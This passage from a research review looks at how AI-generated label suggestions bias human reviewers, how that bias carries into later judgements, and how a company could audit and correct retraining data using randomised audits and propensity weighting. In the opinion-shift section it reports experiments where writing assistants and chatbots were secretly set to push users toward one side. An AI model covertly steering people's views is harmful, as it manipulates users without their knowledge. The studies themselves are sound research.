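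GPT-4's average F1 across the 20 tags was .47 when scored against the majority labels of unaided reviewers and .79 when scored against those of reviewers who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's tags were the same in both comparisons, so the entire gain came from the change in the reference labels. Llama 3.1, an open-weight model that Schroeder and colleagues tested in the same way, went from .44 to .79. GPT-4's score rose from .28 to .82 for a tag about trust in community organisations but stayed at .81 for one about life after the pandemic, so a single correction factor would not fix the inflated scores.

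The company would have the same problem. A model that always suggests "user error" matches 20% of unaided labels on these reports and 68% of assisted ones. A manager who saw only the second figure might think the model was right about two thirds of the time.

When Schroeder and colleagues scored Llama's tags against GPT-4's, the average F1 was .62, well above either model's score against unaided people. A second language model is therefore a poor substitute for unaided reviewers, since it may apply a tag in the same way as the first.

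### Policy experts

Crowdworkers with no stake in the subject might be unusually easy to sway. Choi, Akter and colleagues (*The LLM Effect*, 2024) instead studied four international policy experts, who assigned topics to paragraphs from interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one interview with GPT-4's suggestions and another without.

GPT-4 had a precision of 44% and a recall of 58% against the unaided experts' labels, for an F1 of about 0.50. Against the labels experts made with suggestions, its precision was 71% and its recall 80%, for an F1 of about 0.75. The experts worked at 225 words a minute with suggestions and 96 without, so they had a practical reason to like the suggestions.

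The rise in recall suggests that seeing suggestions also made experts less likely to add labels of their own, which *a* does not capture. Of the labels that experts applied unaided, 42% were ones GPT-4 had not proposed, compared with only about a fifth when they saw its suggestions. Experts may have stopped looking once they had dealt with the model's list. An earlier stage of the study, in which the experts drew up the list of topics, showed a similar difference. Two experts who started from GPT-4's topics finished with a joint list of 12, mostly taken from the model, while two who started from nothing finished with 27. The list that all four agreed on had 20 topics, five of which GPT-4 had missed. Where reviewers can add their own answers, an audit should therefore also count how many they add with and without suggestions.

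*WhoSaidIt* (2026), which presents a multilingual dataset, cites both experiments as the reason its annotators saw the model's answers only after giving their own.

### What makes reviewers miss errors

In *Bias in the Loop*, Jacob Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each worker judged ten suggested figures. The researchers presented these as AI output but had written them by hand, so they knew exactly which ones were wrong. They varied three things at random:

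- whether a worker who rejected a figure also had to enter the right one
- whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong
- whether the most accurate 10% of workers would earn a bonus of £0.75.

Workers who had to enter the right figure rejected fewer suggestions. They missed more real errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy was no lower, at 68% against 66% for the others. This difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for workers' characteristics. The extra effort mostly changed which mistakes people made, but that still matters for retraining, because a reviewer who misses an error confirms the model's mistake. The researchers suggest having one group flag errors and another correct them, so that nobody has to do extra work when they reject a suggestion.

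Neither the first three suggestions nor the bonus had a consistent effect. Each worker saw only ten tables, so the experiment could not test how trust develops over months. The bonus, a small prize for the top tenth, may also not have seemed worth the effort.

Among the roughly 1,200 workers who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Workers with a more favourable view of AI missed more errors and were less accurate overall than sceptics, though sceptics rejected more correct figures. The researchers did not assign attitudes at random, so something else about sceptical people may explain the difference. Either way, a company that picks reviewers from its employees who are keen on AI may get a higher *a* than it expects.

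Workers caught 82% of figures with a spelling or digit mistake and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but they caught 31% when spotting the error required understanding the reporting rules.

The experiment had no group without suggestions, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 69% was blind acceptance. People finding the figure themselves might have misapplied the same rules. The results can therefore show which conditions go with missed errors, but they cannot give a value for *a*.

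### Earlier studies of pre-annotation

Linguists call draft labels *pre-annotation* and have argued about its effects since the Penn Treebank, whose makers preferred correcting a program's output to labelling words by hand. *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development* (Fort and Sagot, 2010) gives the figures behind that preference. Labelling by hand took twice as long, doubled the rate of disagreement and produced about 50% more errors.

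Fort and Sagot wanted to know how good the program had to be, so they trained eight versions of a tagger, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. The versions' accuracies ranged from 66.5% to 96.4%. Two annotators labelled sentences from scratch and later corrected a tagger's output on the same sentences.

| Annotator | Tagger accuracy | From scratch | Correcting the tagger |
|---|---|---|---|
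| More accurate | 81.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| More accurate | 96.4% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| Less accurate | 81.6% | 94.6% | 95.2% |
| Less accurate | 96.4% | 94.1% | 97.1% |

The better annotator did worse with the weak tagger, while the other annotator improved with either tagger. The samples were so small that the biggest loss, 2.3 points, amounts to about a dozen words, and Fort and Sagot attribute it to lapses in concentration. Both annotators may also have done better the second time because they had already seen the sentences. The change in the kind of error bears more directly on retraining. The better annotator made scattered mistakes when working from scratch, but repeatedly labelled past participles as adjectives when correcting the best tagger, which often made that error itself.

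Berzak and colleagues' experiment, whose main results appeared earlier, used five students with two months' training and several months' experience of the task. For each sentence, the students were randomly assigned to label it from scratch or to review one of the parsers' outputs. The drafts influenced reviewers even though they did not know where a draft came from and the form made them actively approve every word so that they could not skip any.

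Other studies found no loss of quality. Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023), in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, had four annotators mark the grammatical structure of Czech sentences. With no other aids, they got 95.0% of words right when correcting a parser's output and 94.5% from scratch, a difference within the margin of error. Working from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long. In *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification*, two annotators marked personal details in pathology reports. Starting from drafts made them faster and made little difference to quality, though the researchers warn that a different tool could do harm. Lingren, Deleger and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating the impact of pre-annotation on annotation speed and potential bias*, tested for bias in labels on clinical trial announcements. *Bias in the Loop* cites their work among studies that judge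 quality by agreement between annotators, which can overstate quality when everyone has seen the same draft.

### Why the studies disagree

Studies disagree largely because they measure different things. Mikulová and colleagues report no loss of accuracy, but they also attribute the higher agreement among assisted annotators to the parser's influence. The annotators may therefore have adopted many of the parser's suggestions without becoming less accurate.

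Suppose the model is right on a share *x* of items, unaided reviewers are right on a share *q*, and reviewers adopt right and wrong suggestions equally often. Their assisted accuracy is then

ax + (1 − a)q.

This is higher than *q* whenever the model is more accurate than the reviewers, however much they copy. For example, if the model is right 95% of the time, reviewers are right 90% of the time and *a* is 0.6, average accuracy rises from 90% to 93%. But on the items the model gets wrong, accuracy falls from 90% to 36%, assuming those items are no harder than the rest. Retraining most needs human corrections on those items, and an average over all items doesn't show the drop.

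Suggestions often look harmless in studies with accurate models, such as the German tweet experiment described earlier, because reviewers see few wrong ones to copy. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on AI in education, warns that drafts from a language model can lower people's accuracy when the model is wrong.

The formula does not fully explain the Czech result. The parser was less accurate than the annotators, so copying it indiscriminately should have made them somewhat less accurate. They may have caught certain kinds of error. The project had changed some labelling rules since the parser was trained, and annotators who knew the new rules would presumably have watched for those cases. The answer key could also have hidden some loss of accuracy. The team built it from two from-scratch and two assisted versions of each text, and the people who wrote the guidelines settled any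 disagreements. They might have accepted some of the same plausible parser errors that annotators had missed.

To compare influence directly across studies, we need the same measure for each. The audit formula can provide one wherever researchers report how often the suggestions matched unaided labels and how often they matched assisted labels. Berzak and colleagues made the same calculation under another name when they measured how much a parser's apparent error rate fell on labels made from its output.

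| Study | Reviewers | Match with unaided labels | Match with assisted labels | Implied *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schroeder and colleagues | Majorities of five crowdworkers | 40% | 81–87% | 0.68–0.78 |
| Choi and colleagues | Four policy experts | 44% | 71% | 0.49 |
| Berzak and colleagues | Trained students | 82% | 88–89% | 0.32–0.39 |

Individual crowdworkers appear to be about as suggestible as the policy experts, even though their figure is the highest. That figure describes majority votes, which magnify the effect of a suggestion when it moves support for a tag from below half to above it. If every tag were equally appealing, individual workers with an *a* of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 would produce the same majorities. Real tags vary in appeal, so this conversion is only approximate.

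On this evidence, subjectivity seems to matter at least as much as expertise. Themes and policy topics allow several defensible answers, so a reviewer can accept a plausible suggestion without feeling that anything is wrong, whereas grammar has a detailed rulebook to check against. Fort and Sagot describe earlier work on Hindi and Bangla in which training did help, with drafts influencing untrained annotators more than trained ones. But Berzak and colleagues' students had months of practice, a rulebook and a form designed to prevent passive approval, and they still adopted about a third of the suggestions they would otherwise have rejected.

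## Effects of suggestions on later choices

A randomised audit hides the suggestion on some reports to obtain unaided judgements. But the reviewers have already seen suggestions on hundreds of other reports. If those suggestions still influence them, their judgements in the audit will not be free of the system's influence. The share who choose "user error" without a suggestion may then rise from 20% to 30%, even though it would still be 20% among people who had never used the system.

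Suggestions could affect reviewers' later choices in at least three ways. Reviewers might pick up the system's bias. They might come to prefer an answer because they believe they chose it. Where the task involves opinion, they might change their minds about the subject.

### Learning the system's bias

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied a feedback loop from people to a model and back to people. Fifty participants each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, for half a second per array, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their 5,000 answers did so for 65% of new arrays.

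The classifier probably exaggerated the bias because the labels were noisy. Participants were right only 63% of the time, so the classifier could gain accuracy by favouring the more common answer. To check this, the researchers retrained it on two artificial sets of labels, both 53% "more sad". Its bias stayed at 3 points when the labels were otherwise accurate, but when they were otherwise random it always answered "more sad", just as the majority classifier in the incident example always suggests "user error".

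Fifty new participants then judged 150 arrays alone and chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Over the next 300 arrays, they gave an initial answer, saw the classifier's answer and decided whether to change their own. When the classifier disagreed, they switched 33% of the time. More importantly, their initial answers also shifted, from 50.7% "more sad" in the first block of 50 arrays to 61.4% in the last. That is about three quarters of the way from their original 49.9% to the classifier's 65%. A company that stored only the initial answers would have counted them as unaided judgements, although they reflected much of the classifier's bias.

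Glickman and Sharot repeated the procedure with people in place of the classifier. Fifty participants studied 100 answers from the original group and then judged ten arrays alone. They chose "more sad" 55% of the time, so they did not measurably amplify the bias. Another 50 participants saw this second group's answers. They changed their answers in only 11% of disagreements, and the share of "more sad" among their own first answers rose only slightly, from 50.6% to 51.5%.

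Part of the difference arose because the classifier's answers were more biased than people's, and part because participants knew the classifier's answers came from an AI. When the researchers told participants that the classifier's answers came from a person, participants still drifted, but only to 55% in the last block. Participants also reached 55% when the researchers told them that people's answers came from an AI. Removing the AI label might therefore reduce carry-over without eliminating it.

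Carry-over can improve judgement as well as bias it. In another experiment, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 percentage points on average raised their estimates by about 2 points within 30 trials. A follow-up with five blocks of trials found a bias of about 5 points. An algorithm that was always correct cut participants' average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two effects were equally large. Asking reviewers whether the system has changed their judgement is therefore unlikely to reveal a learned bias.

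Seeing a system's output can change people's later choices even if they never accept or reject it. Glickman and Sharot showed participants pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, 85% of which depicted white men. When asked to pick the most likely financial manager from a line-up of six people, participants chose a white man 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% of the time afterwards. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase.

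These experiments measured judgements during the exposure or soon after it, and Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the bias lasts. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), participants played clinicians diagnosing an invented disease from the colour of cells in tissue samples, using a simple rule that people could apply well on their own. They classified 60 samples with recommendations from a simulated AI that made systematic errors, then 25 without help. In an earlier study by the same researchers, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the help stopped.

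The new experiments tested whether warnings reduce this effect. Telling participants that the AI was wrong 20% of the time reduced the effect more than telling them that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about errors and bias also helped. In the last experiment, participants with AI support still made more errors than a control group of 78 people who never had that support.

Vicente and Matute also describe a medical case reported by Kwong and colleagues. A group of clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions, apparently because they had worked out which criteria it used. Only one group was observed, but the case suggests that experienced staff can adopt a model's criteria without anyone intending it.

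### Preferring what one believes one chose

A reviewer who accepts the suggestion "user error" may later remember it as their own judgement. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s that choosing something makes people like it more. This is hard to prove, because a choice also reflects a preference the person already had. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues avoided this problem by deceiving people about what they had chosen.

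In a 2005 experiment, participants pointed to the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter sometimes used a card trick to hand them the other photograph and asked why they had picked it. Participants noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, and often gave reasons for a choice they had not made. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, tested whether presenting people with a false choice as their own affects what they choose next. Forty participants chose between 15 pairs of faces and explained six of their choices. In three of those six, the experimenter had swapped the chosen face for the rejected one. Participants then chose from all the pairs again, without swaps. They picked the same face as before 93% of the time when there had been no swap, but only 57% of the time after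 a swap. When they had not noticed the swap, the figure was 44%.

The 44% figure probably overstates the effect of a swap going unnoticed, because someone who hardly cares which face they pick is less likely to spot a swap and more likely to choose differently the second time. The gap between 93% and 57% does not have this problem, because it includes every swap and participants had no say in which pairs the experimenter swapped.

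The effect may not last. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, ran a computerised version with 32 people in Singapore. On the same day, participants rated the face they had originally chosen above the rejected one by 0.91 standard deviations when the faces had not been swapped and by 0.38 when they had. When 25 of them rated the faces again about two weeks later, the gaps were 0.58 and 0.55 respectively. Most of the original difference had gone, though the sample was too small to rule out a small lasting effect.

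The effect of a suggestion on later choices may also depend on whether people feel that the choice was theirs. In an experiment by Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan, described in *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, people chose arbitrarily between options they could not see. They liked the chosen option more afterwards only if they believed that they, not a computer, had chosen it. If that applies to reviewers, a suggestion they remember as their own decision would affect their later choices more than one they remember as the system's. But the finding is not robust. *Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression* found no change in liking after a similar blind choice by 44 people, and attributes this to the small size of such effects.

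Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested for choice blindness in the kind of data that developers use to train language models. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of AI-written answers and selected the better one. On four of the 20 trials, the next page showed them the answer they had rejected, under a heading stating that they had selected it, and asked them to justify the choice. Workers failed to detect 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 detected none of their four.

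This result supports only limited conclusions. The software recorded each choice before the swap, so the swap could not have changed the label. The workers never chose between the same answers again, so the experiment cannot show whether their preferences changed, as Johansson and colleagues' experiment did. The justification page also showed only one answer, so noticing a swap depended partly on memory. A swap counted as detected only if the worker explicitly objected in writing, so a worker who felt that something was wrong but wanted to finish the task counted as having missed it.

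The written justifications suggest that many workers remembered something of their original choice. Of these justifications, 35% matched the answer the worker had originally selected, and 21% drew on the swapped text. Another 36% were too vague to trace to either answer, such as "good response", and the remaining 9% came from trials in which the worker detected the swap. Workers therefore clearly defended an answer they had rejected in about a fifth of trials, far less than the 91% in which they did not detect the swap.

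The experiment shows that asking a reviewer to confirm or explain a stored decision is a poor way to check it. If a fault in the incident tool recorded "defect" as "user error", many reviewers would probably approve the wrong record and some would give reasons for it. Wu also trains reward models, which score a language model's answers, on corrupted preferences. Those corruptions are artificial swaps in an existing dataset and did not come from the workers in this experiment.

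### Shifts of opinion

Whether a report describes a defect is mostly a question of fact, but many reviewers judge matters of opinion, such as whether a comment is offensive or an argument is persuasive. If their views on the subject changed, they would label even items unlike those they had seen before differently.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant that suggested how to continue their text and that the researchers had secretly instructed to favour one side. In a survey after the task, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media called it good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Opinions shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. Most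 participants did not notice that the assistant was biased, and even among those whose views it contradicted, only 30% did.

Laziness does not explain the whole effect, because participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves, and the assistant also influenced the posts of people who spent four to six minutes on them. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) offers a possible reason, based on interviews with 19 writers and records of 1,291 writing sessions. Reading and judging suggestions became a central part of the writers' work and replaced some of the effort they would otherwise have put into forming ideas. They still felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

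The 2023 study did not measure opinions before the task, but a follow-up by an overlapping team did. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total. In the first, as Dolan (2026) recounts in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, an assistant that favoured standardised tests in education moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than a plain list of the same arguments did. The second experiment measured opinions on topics such as the death penalty and fracking weeks before people wrote about them. The opinions of people who wrote with the assistant moved from that baseline towards the position it favoured, while those of people who wrote alone did not.

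About 30% of participants in the first experiment accepted none of the suggested words, yet their opinions shifted too. When a system retrains on reviewers' choices, a low acceptance rate therefore doesn't guarantee that its suggestions have left their judgement unchanged. Warnings didn't help, whether people received them before or after writing, although they had helped in Vicente and Matute's tissue task. One difference is that a person who distrusts a diagnosis can look at the cells again, but can't check an opinion about the death penalty that way.

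A much longer experiment found almost no effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

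The results are compatible if the effect depends on how much attention people give the subject. Jakesch and colleagues made everyone write about it and surveyed them soon afterwards, whereas the chatbot discussed it only if the user raised it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a persuasive conversation. Reviewers have less freedom than chatbot users because their job is to look at suggestions, often on the same question many times a day. The near-zero result is therefore only limited reassurance for a company that retrains on reviewers' decisions.

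The available evidence on how long opinion shifts last comes from studies of open persuasion. Psychologist David Rand reports in Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) that about half of the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* finds that conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but never more confident. No one has yet measured the effect of writing assistants on opinions over weeks or months.

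There is even less evidence on experts. In *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, Requarth (2026) argues that spotting a wrong suggestion is a different skill from noticing that one's whole view of a problem has shifted. A specialist could reject every bad suggestion and still end up thinking about the questions the system raised. But Requarth is arguing by analogy with other biases, and acknowledges that nobody has followed scientists who use AI in their own field to see whether their thinking changes.

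### What carry-over would cost the company

Suppose that working with the system has raised the share of reviewers who choose "user error" unaided from 20% to 30%, a shift similar in percentage points to the one in Glickman and Sharot's last block. With *a* still at 0.6, the assisted share is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72. The audit would correctly estimate the adoption probability as (0.72 − 0.30) / 0.70 = 0.6. It would also report the unaided share as 30%, but it would not detect the rise from 20%.

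Correcting the model with unaided labels then takes more of them, and the number depends on who supplies them. Let *p′* be the rate at which reviewers who have used the system choose "user error" without seeing a suggestion. Reviewers who have never used it still choose "user error" 20% of the time. The table gives the fraction of unaided labels needed to change the model's suggestion to "defect".

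| Unaided share among exposed reviewers (*p′*) | Fraction needed from exposed reviewers | Fraction needed from never-exposed reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (no carry-over) | over 37.5% | over 37.5% |
| 0.3 | over 52% | over 42% |
| 0.4 | over 72% | over 46% |
| 0.5 | impossible | over 50% |

At *p′* = 0.5, exposed reviewers are evenly split even without a suggestion, so adding more of their unaided labels cannot produce a majority for "defect". People who have never seen the system's suggestions can still correct the error, but they would have to supply half the labels.

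### A test for carry-over

The company can measure the shift by comparing the unaided judgements of exposed and unexposed reviewers on the same reports. The comparison is cleanest if it starts before anyone has used the system. All reviewers first label the same set of reports without suggestions, and the company then randomly assigns each reviewer to work with or without the system. After a month or two, both groups label the same new set of reports, again without suggestions.

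If the use of "user error" rises from 20% to 30% in the exposed group and from 20% to 22% in the unexposed group, the estimated carry-over is 8 percentage points. The other 2 points reflect something that affected everyone, such as a change in the product or the guidelines. A company whose staff already use the system can no longer measure their baseline, but it can randomly assign new recruits to the two groups. Comparing long-serving users with newcomers would provide much weaker evidence, because they also differ in experience.

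To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 30%, the test needs about 290 independent labels per group. Labels from the same reviewer are not independent, since some people lean towards "user error" on every report. If the correlation between two labels by the same person is 0.05 and each person labels 30 reports, the company needs about 24 reviewers per group. Giving each reviewer hundreds of reports would lower that number only to about 15, so a small company may be able to detect only a large shift.

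A difference between the groups is not always harmful. Glickman and Sharot's accurate algorithm made people better at the task, and a good model might teach reviewers to recognise a fault they used to miss. The company should therefore include some reports whose cause engineers later established by examining the product. If exposed reviewers have moved towards the model only where it was right, they have learned something useful, though their agreement with it is still not independent evidence.

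Rotating reviewers can limit each person's exposure to the system's suggestions. Reviewers might alternate between weeks of assisted and unaided work, or move to a different type of report before they absorb the system's habits on the first. The right length of break is unknown. The face preferences in Taya and colleagues' study had largely faded after two weeks, whereas some of the opinion shifts from open persuasion lasted a month. The company can find out what length works for its own task by repeating the unaided test at the end of a break.

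If every reviewer takes a turn on assisted work, nobody remains unexposed to the system's suggestions. The company therefore has to set aside an unexposed group before rotation begins and keep those reviewers off the assisted tool permanently. They also need separate training and access to the raw reports only, because a database of past decisions would show them what their exposed colleagues decided under the system's influence. If exposed reviewers rewrite the labelling guidelines, their new examples could also pass the model's bias to the unexposed group.

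## Choosing which candidates to show and correcting for it

Even reviewers who have never been influenced by the system can judge only the candidates they are shown. This hardly matters when the choice is between "defect" and "user error". It matters more if the company adds a second task, in which the system suggests which of 44 known faults caused the problem in each report labelled "defect".

Suppose faults A and B each cause half the reports of one type. The model can't tell the reports caused by A from those caused by B and, by chance, scores A at 0.51 and B at 0.49. If the tool displays only the top-scoring fault, reviewers see A every time. Over 1,000 reports they accept it about 500 times, and B gets no approvals. A training procedure that counts missing approvals as rejections will push B's score towards zero. A procedure that ignores undisplayed candidates will leave B at 0.49,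 and the tool will keep displaying A unless a chance run of rejections pushes A's score below 0.49.

Retraining corrects scores that are too high, because the tool shows those candidates and reviewers reject them. Scores that are too low can persist. If B caused 60% of the reports and A 40%, but the model scored B at 0.35, A's 40% acceptance rate would keep A ranked above B.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated the same problem in recommenders. Their 100 simulated users had fixed tastes and chose items partly by preference and partly by position in the list. When a recommender trained only once, users' choices became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations, then returned to the ideal level. When it retrained at every step, the choices kept growing more alike, but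 users did not value them correspondingly more. This happened with all four ordinary types of recommender, but not with random recommendations. Users whose choices became most like their nearest neighbour's tended to lose the most value.

The simulated users knew, on average, 98% of an item's value before choosing it, so poor judgement can't explain much of the effect. But the researchers invented the tastes and the items, so the simulation can't predict how large the effect would be on a real platform.

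### Recording and varying what reviewers see

The company should first log every display, recording which faults appeared, in what position, under which model version, and the probability that the system would put each one there. It has to store the probability at the time of display, because the next retraining round replaces the model that produced it. Chaney and colleagues recommend that even teams that don't yet correct their data at least log information about the recommender. This takes some storage and engineering work. The corrections described below depend on the log, though it doesn't remove any bias by itself.

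Next, the company can reserve a place for a randomly drawn candidate. Suppose the tool now lists five faults. The four highest-scoring faults keep their places, and the system draws the fifth at random from the other 40. Each of those 40 then appears on 2.5% of reports, or about 250 times in 10,000.

Replacing the fifth-ranked fault with a random one makes the list worse. Suppose the fifth-ranked fault is right for 4% of reports, and the 40 faults in the random draw are together right for 12%. A random draw is right only 0.3% of the time, so the list misses the right fault on 3.7 more reports in every 100. Using the random place on one report in ten cuts that loss to 0.37, but each fault then appears only about 25 times in 10,000 reports. The random candidate's position in the list should also vary, since reviewers would soon learn to ignore a last place that is nearly always wrong.

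The company can also shuffle all five faults, so that each appears equally often in every position and none has an advantage. However, the best candidate is then often near the bottom, where reviewers take longer to find it or miss it. In *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) propose a less disruptive experiment that swaps the top result with one from a randomly chosen position. The swaps are used to measure how much position matters, so only a small part of the traffic needs them.

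Finally, reviewers need a "none of these" button and a field for their own answer. Without them, a reviewer whose list lacks the right fault has to pick the least bad one, and the log stores that as an approval. A free answer can also reveal a fault that isn't among the 44. But typing takes time, and somebody has to recognize that "cracked seal" and "seal split" are the same fault. The field should be optional, because crowdworkers in *Bias in the Loop* rejected fewer suggestions when they had to supply the right figure. An empty field is weak evidence that the list was complete, since the policy experts described earlier added fewer labels of their own once they had seen the model's.

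### Weighting choices by the chance of being seen

A *propensity* is the probability that a given candidate was shown or looked at. Suppose reviewers look at position 1 on 90% of lists and at position 3 on 30%. Two faults, each displayed 100 times in one position, give these results:

| Position | Propensity | Choices in 100 displays | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 18 | 0.18 / 0.9 = 0.20 |
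| 3 | 0.3 | 12 | 0.12 / 0.3 = 0.40 |

The raw counts favour the fault in position 1. But a reviewer has to look at a fault before choosing it, so

P(choice) = P(look) × P(choice given a look).

Dividing the observed rate by the propensity gives the rate among reviewers who looked. That rate is twice as high for the fault in position 3, which reverses the order.

*Inverse propensity weighting* counts each choice 1/q times in training, where q is its propensity, the chance that the reviewer looked at it. A choice at position 1, where q is about 0.9, counts about 1.1 times, and one at position 3, where q is about 0.3, counts about 3.3 times. The weights are right on average because a fault that a reviewer would choose on sight adds 1/q with probability q and nothing otherwise, which averages to 1. If the system also picks candidates at random, q is the chance that a candidate is displayed multiplied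 by the chance that the reviewer looks at it if it is displayed.

The company can't see where reviewers look, but it can use the swap experiment to estimate how often they look at one position relative to another. If reviewers choose the same faults 18% of the time in position 1 and 6% of the time after a swap to position 3, they look at position 3 a third as often as position 1. The company needs only this ratio, because multiplying every propensity by the same number doesn't change which fault ranks highest. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2019) avoids additional swaps by using logs from several rankers that put the same item in different positions. A company that has deployed several versions of its model may already have such logs.

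Joachims and colleagues tested weighting on a live search engine for scientific articles. They spent seven days estimating propensities from swaps, then trained two rankers on 21 days of clicks, one with weights and one without. To compare two rankers, they merged both sets of results into one list and counted the clicks on each ranker's results. The weighted ranker won on 95 queries and lost on 60, with 102 ties. It also beat the engine's existing hand-tuned ranker by 87 to 48, with 83 ties.

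This test covered one round of training. Stoecker and colleagues screened 347 papers for ways to reduce bias in feedback loops and found only 24 that met their criteria, which included testing over several rounds or on live users. In a preliminary test with repeated retraining, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting could make users' choices less alike and more valuable to them. But De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, warn that a one-off correction for unfairness may fail because the continuing loop can bring the disparity back. The company also needs to keep re-estimating propensities, because each new model changes the chance that a fault appears, and reviewers may look further down the list once they trust the top less.

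### Small and zero propensities

Weighting removes bias but makes random errors larger. In the example, the 95% margin is about ±0.08 for the fault in position 1 and ±0.21 for the one in position 3. The difference between the two estimates is 0.20 ± 0.23, so 100 displays of each are too few to be confident that the order really reverses. With 400 displays of each and the same rates, the margin on the difference would be about ±0.11.

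Faults in the random place are harder to measure. Each appears on 2.5% of reports, and if reviewers look at it 40% of the times it appears, its propensity is 0.01 and each choice counts 100 times. If reviewers who see the fault would choose it 40% of the time, the company should expect four choices in 1,000 reports. But there could easily be two or six by chance, which would give corrected rates of 20% or 60%.

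A common remedy is *clipping*, which raises every propensity below some floor to that floor. With a floor of 0.05, no choice counts more than 20 times, but the estimate for this fault falls from 40% to 8%. Clipping brings back part of the bias against rarely seen candidates, but it can still help when data are scarce. In simulations by Joachims and colleagues, the unweighted ranker beat the weighted one on small datasets, and clipping improved the weighted one. With more clicks, the weighted ranker kept improving, while the unweighted one hardly changed.

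In the simulations, overestimating a small propensity was also safer than underestimating it. If the company believed reviewers looked at position 3 only 10% of the time, the corrected rate would be 0.12 / 0.1 = 1.2. A rate above 1 is impossible, so this result is a sign that the propensity estimate is too low or the sample too small.

Reweighting logged choices can't correct for a fault that was never shown, because the logs contain no choices of that fault to weight. The proof that weighting is unbiased requires every relevant item to have a propensity above zero. If a tool always lists the five top-scoring faults, the other 39 have a propensity of zero.

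Ovaisi, Ahsan and colleagues (2020) adapt Heckman's two-stage method from econometrics, which corrects for how items entered the sample, to try to identify relevant documents that users never saw. Islam (2026), in *Unbiased Recommender Systems with Implicit Feedback*, objects that Heckman-based methods assume linear relationships. It instead corrects for position by predicting each item's rank from its features, then adding the unexplained part of the rank to the model that predicts clicks. This needs neither propensities nor randomised lists, and it beat earlier methods on three benchmark datasets and one industrial dataset. Such methods may reduce the need for experiments, but any score for a fault that reviewers have never seen is an extrapolation from the faults they have seen, and the company can test that score only by showing reviewers the fault.

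### When candidates compete

Weighting by position also doesn't account for competition from the other candidates on the list. *Choice models* do, by including every candidate shown. The most common, the multinomial logit, gives each candidate a strength and predicts that reviewers will choose it with a probability equal to its strength divided by the total strength of all candidates on the list. A candidate of strength 2 is chosen half the time when shown with two of strength 1, and a fifth of the time when shown with two of strength 4.

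The model can treat "none of these" as another option with a fixed strength. Without that option, it learns only which faults people choose over others, and can't distinguish a list of good candidates from a list of bad ones.

The right model of user choice is hard to know in advance. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* compares two models that both predict people will choose a weak item over a strong one 11.9% of the time. When a third item of middling strength is added, one model predicts that the weak item's share will fall to 9.0%, and the other predicts 5.3%. A company that assumed the wrong model would therefore misjudge how good the weak item was.

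The paper's method learns the pattern of competition from the data instead of assuming it. On artificial data, it recovered preferences reliably under several kinds of choice behaviour, whereas the older models did so only when their assumptions were correct. The method still assumes that the random part of each option's appeal is independent of the others. This assumption may not hold for near-duplicates such as "worn seal" and "cracked seal", which take choices mainly from each other.

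### When rank itself persuades

Inverse propensity weighting assumes that position affects only whether reviewers look at a fault. But reviewers may also believe that a fault is more likely to be right because it is at the top, which is called *trust bias*. *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (Agarwal, Wang and colleagues, 2019) models this with two probabilities that a person will click an item they have looked at, one for relevant items and one for irrelevant items. Both can depend on position.

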